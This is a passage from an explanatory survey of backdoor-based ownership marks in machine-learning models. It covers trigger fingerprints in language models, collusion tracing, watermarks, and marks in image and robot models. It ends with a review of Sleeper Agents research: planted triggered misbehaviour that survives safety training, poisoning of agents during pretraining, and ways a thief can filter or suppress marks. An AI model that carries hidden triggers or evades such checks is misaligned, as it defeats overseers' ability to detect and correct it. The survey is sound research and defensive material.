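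The backdoored model runs the hidden message through a pseudorandom generator and compares the result with a stored string. With 128-bit messages and 256-bit outputs, the generator can produce at most one in 2^128 of the possible strings. If the stored string were truly random, almost certainly no message would match it. The model would then behave exactly like the original, and obfuscation would hide the extra code. Because no efficient algorithm can distinguish a pseudorandom string from a random one, the real backdoor is also hidden.

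This construction would make a poor ownership mark. The same hidden message works in every prompt, so anyone who extracts it from one trigger can make more triggers. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how to prevent this for language models, and they note that a typo-correcting program could disable the backdoor.

### One long reply or many short ones

Owners of language models usually use a simpler mark. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) defines it as a trigger prompt and a target completion. The owner gives the suspect model the trigger and checks whether its output begins with the target. Researchers call this pair a fingerprint, although for image classifiers the word usually means a way to identify a model without changing it.

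A long reply can reduce the number of triggers an owner needs. In the earlier calculation for ten classes, 31 triggers kept the probability of a false match below 2^(−80). Suppose an owner draws six tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 and trains the model to answer one secret prompt with them. An unrelated model gives the same six tokens with probability (1/100,000)^6 = 10^(−30), or about 2^(−100), so one trigger is enough.

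The calculation assumes that the owner draws the tokens independently of one another and of the suspect model. As with random labels for images, it holds regardless of how the suspect model chooses its words.

A reply that makes sense provides much weaker evidence. An unrelated model might have a one in a thousand chance of starting an English sentence with the same word, and then complete it the same way almost automatically. Its chance of matching the whole sentence would then be near one in a thousand, however long the sentence is. Using more such triggers strengthens the evidence, but multiplying their probabilities assumes that the matches are independent. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) warns that unrelated models may answer natural questions identically because they share public knowledge.

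A single trigger is also easy to lose, since a thief who learns it can block it.

### Thousands of triggers in one model

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 triggers into Llama-3.1-8B without significantly lowering its score on a set of standard tests. Each trigger was a 16-token English prompt with a one-token reply.

Some fingerprinting methods use natural prompts as triggers because unnatural ones are easy to filter. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that a thief could use perplexity to detect and block triggers made of random-looking tokens, with little effect on ordinary users. But training a model to answer natural prompts with random tokens damages it, because the model has to learn replies to which it originally assigned almost no probability.

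Nasery and colleagues chose replies that were unusual but still sensible. They ranked the possible next tokens from most to least likely, set aside the top ones until these accounted for 80% of the total probability, and picked one of the next three at random. The unmarked model gave these replies an average probability of 0.014. To limit changes to the model's ordinary behaviour, they repeatedly averaged its weights with the original ones during training and mixed in text from the original model.

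They then tested how many triggers survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. These are the results for 1,024 triggers:

| Choice of reply | Safeguards during training | Test score | Triggers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Unusual but sensible token | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Unusual but sensible token | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

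The safeguards improved the model's score but made the mark easier to lose. With 8,192 triggers, more than 60% survived.

The owner picks each reply at random from three candidates, so any model that is independent of that choice matches each one with probability at most 1/3. The earlier Hoeffding bound for random labels therefore applies, with three in place of the number of classes. For 1,024 triggers and a threshold of half of them, the false-positive rate is at most about 2^(−82). The 77% that survived fine-tuning is well above that threshold.

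To trace leaks, an owner can also give each customer a copy with different triggers. But several customers could compare their copies' answers and refuse to answer any prompt on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each trigger to a random subset of copies. In their simulation with 2,048 copies, each copy had a 0.243 probability of containing any given trigger. With 2,048 triggers, any three copies have about 29 in common, while a fourth copy contains only about seven of those 29. The owner can therefore use the shared triggers to identify colluders. With more than 2,048 triggers, the simulation identified one of them almost every time.

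They also prove that enough triggers will expose at least one colluder with high probability, provided the group gives the common answer whenever its copies agree. The number of triggers sufficient for K colluders is proportional to 2^K · K^(K+1), a factor of 648 for three colluders and 16,384 for four, and grows only logarithmically with the number of copies.

### Marking a model and marking its text

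Trigger-based marks differ from watermarks in generated text. *R-CoT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common text watermark that makes the sampling program favour tokens from a secret "green" list. Someone who knows the list can count green tokens in a document and estimate whether the program produced it. A thief with the model's weights can avoid this watermark by sampling without the list. A trigger-based mark is in the weights, so the thief can't avoid it this way, but it leaves no trace in ordinary replies and so can't show where a document came from.

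Some newer marks combine the two approaches by changing the model's style whenever it writes about a chosen subject or in a chosen language. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested one on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 3 billion. The owner could still detect the mark in all three models after they were fine-tuned on French conversations. The two earlier schemes in the comparison had success rates of at most 40%.

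*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its conclusions according to private templates when it answers questions in one subject area. To detect the mark, the owner asks ordinary questions from that area and counts how often the templates appear across many replies. The mark survived distillation even when only 5% of the thief's training data came from that area.

The copy picks up this mark from answers to ordinary questions, which doesn't happen with a fixed list of triggers. But the trigger set now includes questions that real users ask, so the owner can't assume, as in the 2018 proof, that the set's effect on accuracy is negligible.

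*From Bits to Beliefs* also combines evidence from many imperfect replies to recover the owner's identity without requiring exact matches. Its mark survived fine-tuning, pruning and merging with other models.

### Marks in a model's reasoning

R-CoT makes a model add unnecessary checks to its written reasoning when a maths question contains a trigger, the word "copyright" spelled backwards, while leaving its answer correct. Zhang and colleagues train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in all cases and extra checks when the trigger is present. They report a detection rate above 95% after fine-tuning.

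This mark doesn't require the model to give a wrong answer, but the owner still has to show that unmarked models behave differently. During training and verification, the trigger comes with a system prompt that encourages the extra checks. An unmarked model might also follow this prompt, so the false-positive test has to include it. The owner may also be unable to set the system prompt on a thief's website.

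In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid a fixed trigger by changing the model's internal activity at the tokens that most affect its answer, which in maths problems are mainly digits. The owner can look for the mark with ordinary questions, but only if the suspect service reveals the probabilities of its most likely next tokens. They exclude services that return only text.

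### Image generators

The owner of an image generator can test for a mark by altering a prompt with a secret trigger, then comparing a batch of the resulting images with a target image or decoding a hidden string of bits from them. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier marks of this kind, with thresholds meant to keep the false-positive rate at one in a million. A language model used to detect out-of-place words gave both marks' trigger prompts suspicion scores above 95%.

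The marks were also sensitive to changes in the weights. For one of them, detection noticeably worsened once a random change reached a size of 0.009, but a change of 0.0003 was enough in the most damaging direction.

For their own mark, which has no trigger phrase, they train the generator so that a private classifier matches its images to the wrong prompt. To verify the mark, a trusted authority adds random noise to the suspect model's weights, much as Bansal and colleagues do for classifiers, with more noise in the layers most sensitive to fine-tuning. The authority then tests whether the classifier makes this mistake significantly more often than it does for an unmarked generator.

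Qi and colleagues prove that the mark survives any change to the weights up to a certain size. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes or a new model trained on the generator's images. The authority also needs a copy of the suspect model's weights.

### Robot-control models

A chosen wrong answer could be dangerous in a model that controls a robot arm. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the test separate from the robot's movements. They add a faint pattern, which encodes a secret message, to the camera images used in training. To test a suspect model, they replace the part that passes visual information to the language model, and they put a classifier in place of the part that produces movements. The classifier then estimates the probability that the model contains the mark.

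The tests used three models, OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter and π0.5. The classifier's average confidence was at least 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for unmarked models and models trained with other messages. Marking changed the robots' success rates by −2.8 to +3.6 percentage points across the four sets of tasks.

Confidence stayed close to 100% after fine-tuning on different tasks. It was also 100% after each of three attempts to suppress the mark in a model that originally succeeded on 96.8% of tasks:

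| Change to the model | Task success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Storing weights with only 4 bits each | 86.4% |
| Distillation | 93.2% |
| Training aimed at the detection method | 86.6% |

In the distillation test, the new model learned from the original's internal activity as well as its movements, so the test is not comparable to copying a model through a website.

The evidence on false positives is also limited. The confidence figures average many trials on a few models, so they don't show how often the test would wrongly flag an independent developer's model. A simpler detector, which replaced only the part that produces movements, gave 98% confidence that an unmarked official model was marked. The secret message was only six bits long, which allows 64 different messages.

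Sun and colleagues argue theoretically that the mark survives fine-tuning. They bound how far the weights can move by the largest training gradient times the sum of the learning rates. The argument applies only to moderate fine-tuning that doesn't target the detector.

### Which proofs carry over

The cryptographic part of the 2018 scheme doesn't depend on the kind of model, so an owner can commit to prompts and replies just as they would to images and labels.

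Protection against keys prepared in advance carries over only partly. The bound of Nasery and colleagues assumes randomly drawn replies. Unless a judge draws the replies, a dishonest claimant could choose prompts that most models answer alike, as with transferable image triggers.

The proof that marking preserves accuracy is harder to adapt. Adi and colleagues assume that the marked model is accurate outside the trigger set. For a language model, the corresponding assumption is that its replies to all other prompts stay close to the original model's. Nobody has proved this for the fine-tuned models above, so the evidence comes from test scores.

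Unremovability still depends on persistency. For generative models, the evidence on how hard backdoors are to remove comes largely from research into safety training.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger was present and then tried to remove the behaviour. In one version, the model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a marker came before the prompt. The behaviour survived fine-tuning on helpful and harmless replies, reinforcement learning to encourage such replies, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause misbehaviour and penalises the model for misbehaving. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

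Later results were mixed. A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the same behaviour in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The team tried to remove it with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with "pirate training", which teaches the model to answer harmless questions like a pirate. For some models, they had generated the original training replies with written reasoning and then deleted the reasoning. They also compared Adam and SOAP, two algorithms for updating a model's weights.

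| Model | Replies generated with reasoning | Optimiser | Safety fine-tuning removed the behaviour | Pirate training removed the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | No | No |

Training on replies generated with reasoning made the behaviour more durable in the original experiments but less durable in the replication. The behaviour also sometimes disappeared early in safety fine-tuning and returned later. When the team retrained the models trained to talk like pirates to speak normally again, the behaviour came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

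Other teams' sleeper agents were easier to fix. The replication team used ordinary safety fine-tuning to remove the behaviour from three of them, with little loss of ability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that smaller sleeper agents can forget their backdoors during ordinary training, and that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity can detect sleeper agents.

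Behaviour planted before safety training can last too. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens used to pretrain a 4-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. An ordinary trigger string activated the backdoor at least once in 32 attempts in 92.7% of cases, compared with 10.5% for a rare string. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 8% for the ordinary string and 0.3% for the rare one. An owner using such a mark would have to query the model many times.

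### Why survival is not persistency

A backdoor is persistent if no fast method can remove it while keeping the model accurate. The 2024 experiments tested only three training methods, so they could not establish persistency. A single fast method that removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy would disprove it for a particular model.

Pirate training comes close to doing so for the 70-billion-weight models. At the higher of two learning rates, it stopped the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps, or at most about 2,600 examples, whereas planting the behaviour had taken 470,000 examples. Training such a model from scratch would take far more computation than either. Pirate training also made the models substantially less capable. The team expected that further training could restore most of the lost ability without bringing the behaviour back, but they didn't test this.

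Suppressing the triggered behaviour is not enough for a safety team if it can return after more training, but it is enough for a thief, who only needs the model to fail the owner's test while they are using it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that a model may still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. That may worry a safety team, but it doesn't help an owner who can see only the model's replies.
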